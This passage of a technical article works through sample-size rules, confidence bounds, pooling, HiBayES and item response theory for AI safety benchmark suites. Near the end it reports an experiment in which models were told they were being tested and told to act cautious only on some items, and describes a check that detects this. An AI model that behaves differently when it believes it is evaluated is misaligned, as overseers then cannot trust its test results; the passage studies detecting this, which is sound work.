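Rules that tie sample size to the number of features don't fit a suite that reports a separate failure rate for each category. They come from methods that estimate many quantities jointly from one sample, and they do matter for some other analyses of the same results. Researchers who need a quick sample size often multiply the number of features by ten. For the 12 hazard categories of the running example, that gives 120 items, half of what the suite already has.

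### Where the rules come from

The best-known rule asks for ten events per variable in logistic regression, which relates a yes/no outcome to several predictors at once. If p is the probability of the outcome, the model is

ln[p/(1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₘxₘ

Each coefficient β measures the effect of one predictor with the others held fixed. An event is a case with the rarer of the two outcomes.

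The usual source for the rule is *A Simulation Study of the Number of Events per Variable in Logistic Regression Analysis*, by Peduzzi, Concato and colleagues (1996). They started from a trial of 673 heart patients, 252 of whom died, with seven predictors such as diabetes and high blood pressure, which gave 36 deaths per predictor. They then generated 500 samples at each of six lower ratios, from 25 deaths per predictor down to two, and compared the coefficients with those from the full trial. They found no major problems at ten or more. With two, more than a third of the estimates for every predictor were wrong by over 100%, and the regression did not converge in about a quarter of the samples.

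For linear regression, which models continuous outcomes, one rule requires at least 50 + 8m cases to test whether m predictors jointly explain any variation in the outcome, and another requires at least 104 + m to test any one of them. Austin and Steyerberg (2015) recount in *The number of subjects per variable required in linear regression analyses* that Green compared such rules with power calculations in 1991.

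Factor analysis looks for a few hidden factors that explain the correlations among many measured variables. *Sample Size in Factor Analysis* (MacCallum, Widaman and colleagues, 1999) lists differing recommendations for the number of cases per variable: three to six, five, and ten. Other recommendations set a fixed minimum of 100, 200 or 250 cases.

| Rule | Sample for 12 features | What it protects |
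|---|---|---|
| 10 events per variable | 120 events | Stable coefficients in logistic regression |
| 50 + 8m | 146 cases | Power to detect a medium-sized joint effect |
| 104 + m | 116 cases | Power to detect a medium-sized effect of one predictor |
| 3 to 10 cases per variable | 36 to 120 cases | Factors that would reappear in another sample |

Each of these methods estimates all its coefficients from the same cases. If most patients with diabetes also have high blood pressure, the model can separate the two effects only by using data from the few who have one without the other. Each extra predictor also gives the model another way to fit chance patterns (overfitting).

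The rules also have different aims. Austin and Steyerberg simulated linear regressions with 13 coefficients and found that two cases per coefficient, or 26 in all, were enough for nearly unbiased estimates and accurate confidence intervals. The 50 + 8m rule would require 154 cases. Both numbers can be right, because an unbiased estimate can still be too imprecise to detect an effect.

### Separate rates need separate samples

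In a partitioned suite, the failure rate for privacy is calculated from only the 20 privacy prompts. Adding a thirteenth category with its own prompts does not change that rate or its confidence interval.

Writing the suite as a regression makes no difference. If each category has its own coefficient, the best-fitting value is the log-odds of that category's observed failure rate, and its standard error is approximately

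1/√(np(1 − p))

where n is the number of items in that category and p is its failure rate. The number of categories does not appear in the formula. The sample size therefore depends on the failure rate and the precision wanted, and a rule of ten items per category ignores both.

With ten items and no failures, the 95% upper limit on a category's failure rate is 25.9%. With one failure, the Wilson interval runs from 1.8% to 40.4%. More useful claims require many more items.

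| Claim about each category | Items per category | Items for 12 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10%, with no failures | 29 | 348 |
| Below 5%, with no failures | 59 | 708 |
| Below 1%, with no failures | 299 | 3,588 |
| Below 0.1%, with no failures | 2,995 | 35,940 |
| A rate near 10%, to within 5 points | 145 | 1,740 |

### How the total grows with the number of dimensions

If each of D dimensions needs n items of its own, the suite needs D × n items. A joint verdict that every dimension is below a limit needs no correction for multiple comparisons, so this total needs no adjustment for one.

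Claims about particular categories do need one, and the total then grows slightly faster than D. With a Bonferroni correction, simultaneous upper limits after no failures require

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05/D

Taking logarithms gives

n = (ln 20 + ln D) / [−ln(1 − p)]

Without the correction, the numerator is ln 20, or about 3. The correction therefore multiplies the items per category by 1 + ln D/ln 20. With 20 categories (D = 20), each needs twice as many items as it would alone.

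Comparisons between two models follow a similar pattern. The number of items is proportional to (z_s + z_p)², where z_p is 0.84 for 80% power. The correction raises z_s from 1.96 to 2.81 for ten categories, so the items per category grow by a factor of

[(2.81 + 0.84)/(1.96 + 0.84)]² ≈ 1.7

For 100 categories, z_s is 3.48 and the factor is about 2.4. The factor grows slowly because the tails of the normal curve shrink roughly as e^(−z²/2), so z_s² increases only with the logarithm of D.

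| Dimensions | Items per dimension to compare two models, relative to one dimension | Clean items per dimension for a 1% limit | Total clean items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 299 | 299 |
| 10 | 1.7 | 528 | 5,280 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 546 | 6,552 |
| 100 | 2.4 | 757 | 75,700 |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 986 | 986,000 |

Going from 10 dimensions to 100 multiplies the total number of items by about 14. Most of that increase comes from having ten times as many categories to fill, and the rest comes from the correction. In a shared-item suite, where each item tests all 100 dimensions, only the correction raises the total, so 757 items would be enough.

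When the budget is fixed, extra dimensions reduce precision. If a model passes all 240 items, the uncorrected upper limit for each category is 7.2% with six categories, 13.9% with 12 and 25.9% with 24. Splitting "fraud" into "investment fraud" and "identity theft" gives a more detailed table but nearly doubles the limit on each part.

### Explaining failures by the attributes of prompts

The number of events per variable does matter when an evaluator wants to know why a model fails. Suppose the evaluator labels each of the 240 prompts by language, length, use of role-play and whether the user claims a professional reason, then fits a logistic regression of failure on these attributes. The regression estimates several effects from the same prompts.

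*Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* defines events per variable as the number of events or non-events, whichever is smaller, divided by the number of estimated parameters. When failures are less common than passes, the relevant count is therefore the number of failures. If the model fails 24 of the 240 prompts, the ten-event rule allows two coefficients. Hazard category alone would use 11, one for each category except the baseline, leaving about two failures per coefficient. At a failure rate of 1%, the whole suite would produce too few failures for even one coefficient.

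Counting cases instead of events is an easy mistake. *Prehabilitative parenteral nutrition and surgery-related muscle loss in patients undergoing major upper gastrointestinal surgery* planned for ten patients per candidate variable and analysed 115 patients. Only 18 had the outcome, so its six-predictor model had three events per predictor. The paper acknowledges the error and presents the model as exploratory.

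Rare failures also cause separation, which happens when a predictor or combination of predictors perfectly divides failures from passes. A milder form occurs when a category has no failures. The best-fitting coefficient for that category is then minus infinity, so the software reports whatever large negative number it had reached when it stopped. Even at a true failure rate of 10%, a suite of 12 categories with 20 items each has a 79% chance of containing at least one category with no failures.

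Firth's correction keeps coefficients finite by adding a penalty to the fit. When hazard category is the only predictor, the penalty is equivalent to adding half a failure and half a pass to each category, so a category with no failures in 20 items gets an estimated failure rate of 0.5/21, or 2.4%. The correction makes the regression usable but adds no information about the category.

### Criticism of the ten-event rule

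Later simulations challenged Peduzzi and colleagues' minimum of ten events per variable. Vittinghoff and McCulloch argued in *Relaxing the rule of ten events per variable in logistic and Cox regression* (2007) that it was too strict, because fewer events per variable gave acceptable results in many situations. Courvoisier and colleagues found in *Performance of logistic regression modeling* (2011) that serious problems could remain even with more than ten.

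In *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion for binary logistic regression analysis*, Van Smeden, de Groot and colleagues (2016) simulated 465 scenarios, with 10,000 data sets each, to explain the disagreement. They concluded that the evidence for the rule was weak. Bias also depended on the size of the true effects, the number of predictors and the total sample size. In one group of scenarios, coefficients based on 15 to 30 events per variable were on average 7.8% too extreme, nearly the same as the 8.4% for 6 to 10 events per variable in another group.

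The earlier studies had also handled separation differently. Researchers usually drop separated data sets from a simulation, which hides some of the bias because those data sets have the strongest apparent effects. Keeping them can distort the results even more. In one scenario with a true coefficient of 1.39, when van Smeden and colleagues raised the software's limit from 25 iterations to 50, fewer separated data sets were dropped and the average error rose from 0.86 to 41.3. A few data sets can therefore determine whether a simulation seems to support the rule.

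Firth's correction brought the bias close to zero throughout, which removes much of the original reason for requiring at least ten events per variable. An adequate sample is still needed, because an unbiased coefficient can have a wide confidence interval. In the simulations by Peduzzi and colleagues, more than a fifth of the estimates for two of the seven predictors were wrong by over 100% even with 25 events per variable.

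The rule still has some support. *A simulation study of sample size demonstrated the importance of the number of events* (Wynants, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2015) recommends at least ten events per variable for data from several centres, where cases from the same centre resemble each other. Prompts that reword the same scenario also resemble each other, so an evaluator has some justification for keeping the rule as a rough minimum.

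### What replaces the rule

Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2020), in *Calculating the sample size required for developing a clinical prediction model*, calculate the sample size from the problem itself. Their method for yes/no outcomes has four requirements, and the largest of the resulting sample sizes is the one to use:

1. Estimate the overall outcome rate precisely, usually to within 5 points.
2. Keep the average error of the predicted probabilities small. The formula comes from simulations by van Smeden, Moons and colleagues, in *Sample size for binary logistic prediction models*.
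3. Limit overfitting, so that predictions need to shrink towards the average by no more than 10%.
4. Keep the model's apparent fit close to the fit it would have on new data.

The first requirement is the ordinary calculation for a single rate. It gives 139 cases for an outcome rate of 10%, 246 for 20% and 385 for 50%, with no reference to the number of predictors. (For a model that fails 1% of requests, a margin of 5 points is far too loose.)

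The third requirement often determines the answer. For m candidate parameters it is

n = m / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

where S is 0.9 for 10% shrinkage. R² is the Cox–Snell version, which measures how much of the variation the predictors explain. Its maximum depends on the outcome rate and is about 0.48 at 10% and 0.11 at 1%.

Suppose an evaluator wants to relate failures to 12 prompt attributes and expects the model's R² to be 15% of its maximum possible value. At a failure rate of 10%, the formula gives about 1,450 items, with 145 failures, or 12 per attribute. At a failure rate of 1%, it gives about 6,700 items, with 67 failures, or fewer than six per attribute. Under the ten-event rule, the evaluator would need 1,200 and 12,000 items, respectively. The formula's results depend heavily on the guess about R². If R² is only 5% of its maximum, the requirement at a 10% failure rate rises to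 nearly 4,500 items.

The required number of events per coefficient varies widely across published calculations. *A study protocol for a predictive model to assess population-based risk of adverse pregnancy outcomes* needed 7.9 events for each of its 118 coefficients. *Development and validation of a prognostic model for the early identification of COVID-19 patients* needed 18 events for each of its 12 coefficients. One example from Riley and colleagues needs 25.5 per coefficient. They also warn that flexible machine-learning methods can need more than ten times as many events per predictor as logistic regression, so an evaluator with 24 failures has too few to train a neural network to predict them.

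### Factor analysis, where the cases are models

An evaluator may also ask whether the 12 hazard categories reflect fewer underlying tendencies. Factor analysis identifies categories whose failure rates rise and fall together across models. Each model is one case, so results from a single model can't support this analysis, however many prompts it answered.

MacCallum and colleagues found no fixed ratio of cases to variables that works for factor analysis. They generated 3,600 samples of 60 to 400 cases with 10 or 20 variables, and checked how well factor analysis recovered the known factors. The most important influence was communality, the share of a variable's variance that the common factors explain. Factor analysis assumes that the remaining variance, which is specific to each variable, is uncorrelated across variables, but in any finite sample there are some correlations by chance. These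 have little effect when communality is high, because the specific variance is small. When communality is low, the sample must be large to keep the chance correlations small.

| Communality | Factors | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| All above 0.6 | Well determined | Can be well below 100 |
| Around 0.5 | Well determined | 100 to 200 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with six or seven variables each | Well over 100 |
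| Mostly below 0.5 | Few, with three or four variables each | At least 300 |
| Mostly below 0.5 | Many, weakly determined | Well over 500 |

These figures are somewhat optimistic because the simulations assumed that the factor model was exactly right and that the researcher knew the number of factors.

In practice, researchers often don't know the number of factors in advance. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, analysed eight safety benchmarks using 134 models. That is nearly 17 models per benchmark, more than any of the ratios listed by MacCallum and colleagues. They preferred a three-factor solution but could not cleanly decide between two and three factors. Two of the three factors rested mainly on two benchmarks each, whereas MacCallum and colleagues describe a well-determined factor as one with at least three or four strongly related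 variables.

More benchmarks of the less represented kinds and more unrelated models would have helped. Of the 192 models that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues originally collected, 36 came from Alibaba's Qwen family, and models from one family probably resemble each other, as several wordings of one prompt do. More prompts would not have helped much, since each benchmark already had at least 200.

In a small suite, however, the number of items per category does affect how many models are needed. Suppose the true failure rates of different models in one category average 10%, with a standard deviation of 5 points. With 20 items, sampling noise adds a standard deviation of about 6.6 points, so only about 36% of the variance in the observed rates reflects real differences between models. The category's communality can't exceed that share, so the category belongs in the lower rows of the table.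 With 240 items, the limit rises to about 87%.

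## Pooling across dimensions and choosing informative items

With 20 items in a category, chance can shift the observed failure rate by more than the true differences between categories. An evaluator can often better estimate the failure rate for one category, such as privacy, by also using results from the other 11, which is called partial pooling. Evaluators can also learn more from a few items by using item response theory to choose those that best separate safer models from less safe ones. Both methods rely on information from outside the items at hand and give inaccurate results when that information doesn't apply.

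### Pulling each category towards the average

The pooled estimate is a weighted average of two rates:

pooled rate = w × category's own rate + (1 − w) × average rate of all categories

w = τ² / (τ² + σ²/n)

Here τ is the standard deviation of the true failure rates across categories, n is the number of items in the category, and σ² is the variance of a single pass/fail result, p(1 − p). A category's observed failure rate gets more weight when the category has many items or when the true rates differ widely between categories.

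Suppose the true rates vary by 5 points around an average of 10%, and the model fails 6 of the 20 privacy prompts. Then τ² is 0.0025, σ²/n is 0.09/20 = 0.0045, and w is about 0.36. The observed rate is 30%, but the pooled estimate is

0.36 × 30% + 0.64 × 10% ≈ 17%

The estimate is lower because few categories in such a suite have a true failure rate near 30%. Many more have a rate near 15%, and each of those has about a 7% chance of showing six or more failures in 20.

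If the true rates follow a Beta distribution with this average and spread, pooling is equivalent to adding 35 imaginary items to each category, 3.5 of them failures. The privacy estimate is then (6 + 3.5)/(20 + 35) = 17.3%. The imaginary items affect a category's estimate less as it gains real items.

| Items in the category | Weight on its own rate | Pooled estimate if 30% of the items fail |
|---|---|---|
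| 10 | 22% | 14.4% |
| 20 | 36% | 17.3% |
| 60 | 63% | 22.6% |
| 240 | 87% | 27.5% |

Across all categories, pooling reduces the typical error from 6.6 points to 4.0. Reaching that precision without pooling would take 55 items per category, or 660 in all. For the privacy category, the 95% interval shrinks from 14.5%–51.9% (Wilson) to roughly 9%–28%.

The gain is smaller in practice because the evaluator has to estimate the average and the spread from the same 12 categories. Even if the true spread is 5 points, in roughly one suite in four the observed rates will vary no more than expected from chance alone. The estimated spread is then zero, and the formula gives every category the overall rate. A Bayesian model avoids this by putting a prior on the spread, but with only 12 categories the choice of prior can strongly affect the results.

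### How pooling can hide a bad category

If the true failure rate for privacy is 30%, the pooled estimate will average about 17%. Suppose evaluators investigate any category with an estimated failure rate above 20%. They would investigate privacy 76% of the time using the raw rate, but only 23% of the time using the pooled rate. But pooling nearly eliminates false alarms. A category with a true failure rate of 10% exceeds the threshold 4% of the time on its raw rate and less than 0.1% of the time on its pooled rate.

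Pooling reduces the average error over all categories, partly by increasing the error in unusual ones. This is a poor tradeoff for a safety evaluation if missing a dangerous category is much worse than investigating a harmless one.

The distribution in the example also implies that fewer than one category in 300 has a failure rate of 30% or more. That may be badly wrong, because a developer could train a model to refuse requests in 11 categories and overlook the twelfth, which would then have a failure rate unlike the others. A distribution with heavier tails would pull an extreme result less strongly towards the average. An evaluator can also exclude a category from the pool if there is reason to think it is different.

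The simplest safeguard is to publish the raw counts beside the pooled estimates and retest any suspicious category. If the evaluator adds 100 new privacy prompts and the model again fails 30% of them, the weight on the category's own rate rises to 77% and the pooled estimate rises to about 25%.

Pooling also raises the estimated failure rate of a category with no failures in 20 items from zero to 6.4%. The higher estimate is more plausible, but it comes entirely from the other categories.

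### HiBayES

In *HiBayES*, Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute present a framework and free software for this kind of analysis. They say it gives robust estimates even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation, and they expect such small samples to become more common because agentic tasks are expensive.

HiBayES uses hierarchical models, in which each level of the data has its own distribution. A subdomain's score varies around its domain's score, which varies around the score of the language model being tested. HiBayES estimates all the levels together and reports a range of probable values for each.

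Luettgau and colleagues demonstrated pooling on three sets of capability results. In the first, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. The estimated pass rates were 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%). With so many questions, pooling barely changed the rates.

The second example compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o on four benchmarks of 257 to 3,498 questions. Ordinary t-tests and the hierarchical model both showed significant differences on two of them. On DS-1000, a coding benchmark, the intervals were 34% to 40% for one model and 47% to 53% for the other. The AI Security Institute's *HiBayES* web summary reports instead that the hierarchical model showed no meaningful differences where t-tests had shown significant ones, but the intervals in the paper don't support that.

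Only the third example has little data for each task, though it has 11,650 attempts in total. Four models each attempted the 165 tasks of GAIA, a benchmark for agents, 10 times per task, with varying amounts of reasoning. On most tasks the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model, which gives each task its own success rate, fitted these results better than a binomial model. o3-mini did better with more reasoning at every level of difficulty. None of the three examples checks the estimates against a known true rate, so they show how to use the method but not how accurate it is on a suite with 20 items per category.

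The prior needs care in a suite that small. In the first two examples, the prior expects domains to differ by only about 0.1 on the log-odds scale. Twenty questions are too few to override that expectation, although thousands can. At a failure rate of 10%, a spread of 0.1 in log-odds is about 0.9 percentage points, which gives a category's own result a weight of less than 2%. The privacy category, with 6 failures in 20, would then have a pooled estimate of 10.4%, which almost completely hides the warning in its observed rate of 30%.

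Luettgau and colleagues also propose treating two models as performing equally well if the narrower interval lies entirely inside the wider one. Small samples make this rule easier to satisfy because their intervals are wide. A model that fails 24 of 240 items has a Wilson interval of 6.8% to 14.4%, and one that fails 3 of 20 has an interval of 5.2% to 36.0%. These models would count as equivalent under the rule, although the second could easily be twice as likely to fail. A non-inferiority test with a margin chosen in advance is safer.

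### NIST's mixed models

Keller and colleagues pooled information across items and models by fitting generalized linear mixed models to the results of 22 frontier language models on three capability benchmarks (GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite). A mixed model treats each question's difficulty as a draw from a common distribution, and the answers of all 22 language models help to estimate that difficulty.

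For generalized accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave scores similar to a simple average but with narrower intervals. Averaging several answers per question also narrowed the intervals, though less. According to NIST, the mixed model's gain depends on the model being well specified, but mixed models provide some ways to check their assumptions and can expose problems in a benchmark. In GPQA-Diamond, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

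The fitted models also show where the variation comes from. The language models averaged about 83% on two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, one with word problems about small tables of data and one about whether arguments are logically valid. On the table task, their answers to the same question were more consistent than on the logic task, but their performance varied more between questions. Repeating questions would therefore reduce the error less on the table task.

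A developer with results for only one model can't get this benefit, because an item's difficulty has to be estimated from other models' answers to it.

### Whether pooling replaces multiplicity corrections

Estimating all the quantities at once is not enough to remove the need for a multiple-comparisons correction, though Luettgau and colleagues give it as the reason a hierarchical model needs none. A regression with a separate, unpooled coefficient for each category also estimates them all at once, and it produces as many false positives as 12 separate tests.

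*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) gives a better reason. A classical correction leaves the estimates unchanged and widens their intervals, whereas partial pooling moves the estimates towards one another. This shrinks chance differences between categories, so fewer of them look real.

In the example with a 5-point spread, pooling multiplies the observed difference between two categories by w but multiplies its standard error only by √w. For a 95% interval to exclude zero, the observed difference therefore has to be at least

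1.96/√w

ordinary standard errors. With 20 items per category, that is 3.25, close to the 3.37 that a Bonferroni correction over all 66 pairs of categories would require. With 240 items per category, it falls to 2.10, while the Bonferroni threshold stays at 3.37. The lower threshold makes sense because differences between categories are then mostly real. Gelman and colleagues likewise expect the largest gains where groups differ little, which is also where false positives are the greatest concern.

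The argument requires the true rates to come from a common distribution that the model describes well. If they do, the true rates average 17% among all categories with 6 failures in 20, so it doesn't matter that the evaluator noticed privacy because it looked worst. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) states the same requirement and describes the question of multiple Bayesian comparisons as still unclear.

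Even when the assumption behind pooling holds, pooling protects against errors only on average across many categories. A Bonferroni bound holds whatever the true rates are, even if one category is far worse than the rest. Pooled estimates are therefore better for finding categories to investigate than for certifying that a particular category is safe.

### Item response theory

Pooling treats the 20 items in a category as interchangeable, but some are much more informative than others. If every model refuses a crude request for bomb-making instructions, the result doesn't help identify which models are safer. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for educational tests, estimates how informative each item is. It is closely related to the mixed models above. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) describes its mixed models for agent benchmarks as versions of the Rasch model, the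 simplest item response model.

The studies of safety benchmarks use the two-parameter model. The probability that a model with ability θ responds safely to an item is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Ability here means a model's tendency to give the response the benchmark rewards, usually a refusal. An item's difficulty, b, is the ability at which a model has a 50% chance of responding safely. Its discrimination, a, is how sharply that chance rises as ability increases. The Rasch model gives all items the same discrimination.

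The information that an item provides about a model's ability is

I = a² × P × (1 − P)

| Discrimination a | Ability minus difficulty | Chance of a safe response | Information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1 | 88% | 0.42 |
| 2 | 3 | 99.8% | 0.01 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 50% | 0.06 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 82% | 0.04 |

An item is most informative when the model is as likely to pass as to fail. Information adds across independent items, and with a standard normal prior, the standard error of the ability estimate is 1/√(1 + total information). Ten items like the one in the top row reduce the standard error to 0.30. The same reduction would take 160 items with a discrimination of 0.5, even if their difficulty exactly matched the model's ability.

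There are two ways to use this. A fixed short test contains items that are informative over the whole range of models, and every model answers the same ones. An adaptive test chooses items separately for each model:

1. Start with an ability of zero, the average of the prior.
2. Send the model the unused item with the most information at the current estimate.
3. Grade the response and update the estimate.
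4. Repeat until the budget runs out or the standard error is small enough.

Either kind of test first needs calibration, in which many other models answer all the items so that the evaluator can estimate a and b.

### Short tests of safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also tested short tests drawn from their eight safety benchmarks, which have 5,255 items in total. They calibrated the items on a random 75% of the models and predicted the full-benchmark scores of the other models. They repeated this with 20 different splits and compared the chosen items with 100 random sets of the same size.

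About ten adaptively chosen items predicted scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test whether models refuse harmful requests, and OR-Bench-Hard tests whether they answer harmless requests that look harmful. The rankings from ten items correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with the full rankings. These benchmarks have 296 to 1,318 usable items, so using ten reduces the number of items by 97% to 99%.

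The researchers also built three fixed 25-item tests, one for each latent ability they had found across the benchmarks. The errors below are on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Latent ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen | Rank correlation, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
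| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing informative items brought almost no benefit for contextual harm. An error of 0.047, or nearly five percentage points, is also too large to tell whether a failure rate is above or below 1%, though it is small enough to rank models whose scores differ widely.

The advantage of adaptive items shrinks as the test gets longer. At 25 items, it was 4% to 21%, and at 50 items, random selection predicted the score at least as well as adaptive selection on five of the eight benchmarks. On a combined score for all eight, adaptive selection kept its advantage for longer. Its error with 25 items was about the same as that of random selection with 55, and the two methods converged after 100 items.

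The advantage of choosing informative items over random ones shrinks as more items are used, partly because a benchmark contains a limited number of highly informative items. Random items also represent the benchmark fairly. The chosen items are the ones on which models disagree, so the evaluator needs a further statistical step to turn their results into a score for the whole benchmark.

Spagliardi and colleagues tested adaptive selection on six benchmarks with fewer models (29 to 82). They held out ten models at a time and looked for the smallest number of items at which the ranking of those ten correlated with the full ranking at 0.90 or higher.

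| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Correlation with the same number of random items |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| Anthropic Red Team | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | over 3,000 | 0.97 |

Six items out of 5,694 is a large reduction, but a correlation of 0.90 among ten models is not a very strict standard. Two pairs of models could swap places, with the models in each pair two ranks apart, and the correlation would still be 0.90. On SafetyBench, random selection reached the target with about 556 items, while the adaptive method had not reached it with 3,000.

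The two studies also report different results on HarmBench. Spagliardi and colleagues found that random items did as well as adaptively selected ones, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found a clear advantage for adaptive selection with ten items. The results don't strictly contradict each other, because the studies used different models and measured success differently, one by rankings and the other mainly by error in the score. But they show that savings reported for one set of models may not carry over to another.

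In Spagliardi and colleagues' study, higher variation in discrimination was only a rough guide to where adaptive selection helped. SimpleSafetyTests had the least variation of the six benchmarks but still benefited.

They also present item response theory as a way to separate models with nearly perfect scores. On Anthropic Red Team, 67 of the 77 models responded safely to more than 95% of the items, yet their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Part of that range comes from the scale, which stretches small differences near 100%. On 1,000 items, a model that scores 99.9% has one failure and a model that scores 99.8% has two, and rescaling cannot make that difference reliable.

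### How stable the item estimates are

Tests for people typically have thousands of test-takers, while a language-model study has far fewer models, and often fewer models than items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had to estimate two parameters for each of OR-Bench-Hard's 1,318 items from at most 192 pass/fail results per item.

Estimates of an item's discrimination can become extreme because of separation, as in logistic regression. If all the safer models pass an item and all the others fail it, the best-fitting discrimination is infinite. An evaluator who picks the items with the highest estimates will pick many whose estimates are high by chance.

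To measure this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves and fitted the items separately on each. They took the 25 items with the highest discrimination in one half and checked how much of that discrimination remained in the other.

| Benchmark | Discrimination retained without priors | With priors |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 28% | 68% |
| HarmBench | 38% | 76% |

The priors pull extreme estimates towards typical values, as partial pooling does for categories, and had little effect on most items. Even with the priors, the items that seemed to discriminate best were a quarter to a third less discriminating on new models.

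There may also be too few models to support two parameters per item. Likelihood-ratio tests rejected the Rasch model on all eight benchmarks, but BIC, which penalises extra parameters heavily, favoured it on seven. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues attribute the BIC result to the size of the penalty and point out that the estimated discriminations vary about tenfold. Item response models with three or four parameters per item fared worse, and the four-parameter version sometimes could not be fitted.

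Larger collections of results exist for capability benchmarks. According to *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), the metabench project calibrated its items on more than 5,000 model records. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) used 1,000 models, enough for the data to outweigh the priors, but only 869 of them were distinct, and they came from 50 combinations of family and size. According to the paper, this does not harm the item estimates. That seems optimistic, because near-copies of a model add less information than unrelated models.

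Several other assumptions can fail:

- Items have to be independent once ability is taken into account, which *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) calls problematic for some AI benchmarks. Several wordings of one scenario break this assumption, and an adaptive test may send them in a row because their estimated parameters are similar.
- The fitted curves have to match the data. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) criticises two earlier projects, including metabench, for reporting no checks of this.
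- The parameters describe a particular group of models. Spagliardi and colleagues warn against treating them as permanent properties of the items. An item that separated last year's models may tell an evaluator nothing about next year's if all of them pass it.

The wording of each item also matters more when there are only ten. Jo and Wilson (2025), in *What Does Your Benchmark Really Measure?*, tested seven small open models on eight language and reasoning tasks with reworded versions of the questions. In 38 of the 56 model-task pairs, the score on the original wording was systematically too high or too low, by up to 15 points. Their adaptive test therefore asks each chosen question in several wordings and averages the results. It needed 4% to 27% of the questions to reach standard errors comparable to those of the full benchmark, although it measures ability and the full benchmark measures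 accuracy. The method requires items calibrated in advance, and its estimates will be wrong if the assumed curve is wrong.

### What a short test leaves out

A short test predicts a model's score on the full benchmark, so it inherits any weakness of that benchmark. It also can't support a bound on rare failures. The bounds for a result with no failures require items drawn at random from the population, but an adaptive test picks items that the model is expected to fail about half the time.

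New kinds of failure are especially easy to miss. Both studies dropped items on which all the models gave the same result, because those items can't help rank the models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues removed 188 of their 5,255 items, mostly for this reason or because responses were missing. But a safety evaluator would want to know if a new model complies with a request that every earlier model refused.

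In the running example, a ten-item test leaves at least two of the 12 categories untested. If a new model failed all 20 items in one category, a random set of 25 items would include none of them about 10% of the time. A set of items chosen to be informative could miss the category every time if earlier models all did well on it.

Calibrated items allow a check that a plain score can't provide. If a model fails easy items while passing hard ones, that improbable pattern may mean it is behaving differently in some parts of the test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and instructed them to be as cautious as possible, either throughout or only on certain items. At a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary models, the check caught 80% to 100% of the runs with selective caution, but only about a fifth of those with uniform caution under two of the three instructions.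 Each percentage comes from 10 or 11 runs, so even 10 detections out of 10 are compatible with a true rate of 72%.

Short tests suit frequent, repeated measurements, such as comparing versions of a model during training. For a one-off evaluation or a small benchmark, Spagliardi and colleagues recommend running all the items. Their advice fits the 240-item suite, where calibrating on 100 models takes 24,000 responses, unless someone has already collected them. A 25-item test then saves 215 responses per model, so the evaluator would have to test 112 more models before the short test saved more responses than the calibration used.

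## How far an overall safety score can be trusted

The overall failure rate is the most precise number a small suite produces, because it uses all the items. It is also easy to misread, since very different category results can give the same overall rate.

### The standard error of an overall score

An overall score is a weighted average of the category rates, with weights w that add up to 1:

S = w₁p̂₁ + w₂p̂₂ + … + w₁₂p̂₁₂

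In a partitioned suite the categories have separate items, so their errors are independent and their variances add. Multiplying a rate by w multiplies its variance by w², which gives

SE(S) = √( Σ w_c² × p_c(1 − p_c)/n_c )

In the running example, each weight is 1/12. If the true failure rate is 10% in every category, each category's measured rate has a variance of 0.09/20 = 0.0045. The variance of the average is 12 × 0.0045/144 = 0.000375, so its standard error is 1.9 percentage points.

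Unequal weights make the score noisier. If child exploitation counts for half the score and the other 11 categories share the rest equally, the standard error rises to 3.5 points. When all the categories are equally noisy, a weighted score is as precise as an equal-weight average of 1/Σw² categories, where w is each category's share of the score. In this example, that is 3.7 categories, or 73 items instead of 240.

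When a suite scores the same items on several dimensions, the errors are correlated, so the formula must also include covariances. Suppose a judge scores 240 items on 12 dimensions, each with a 10% failure rate. The standard error of the average failure rate is 0.6 percentage points if the dimensions are independent, 1.2 if the correlation between them is 0.3, and 1.9 if every item that fails one dimension fails them all.

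The formula treats the 12 categories as fixed. The model from the first section fails all 20 child-exploitation items and four others. If those four are in different categories, its overall rate of 10% has a standard error of only 0.8 points, because nearly all the failures come from a category with no variation. But if someone reads the 10% as an estimate for hazards in general, including ones the suite leaves out, the categories themselves are the sample, and the standard error is the standard deviation of the 12 category rates divided by √12, which is 8.2 points.

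### What the average can miss

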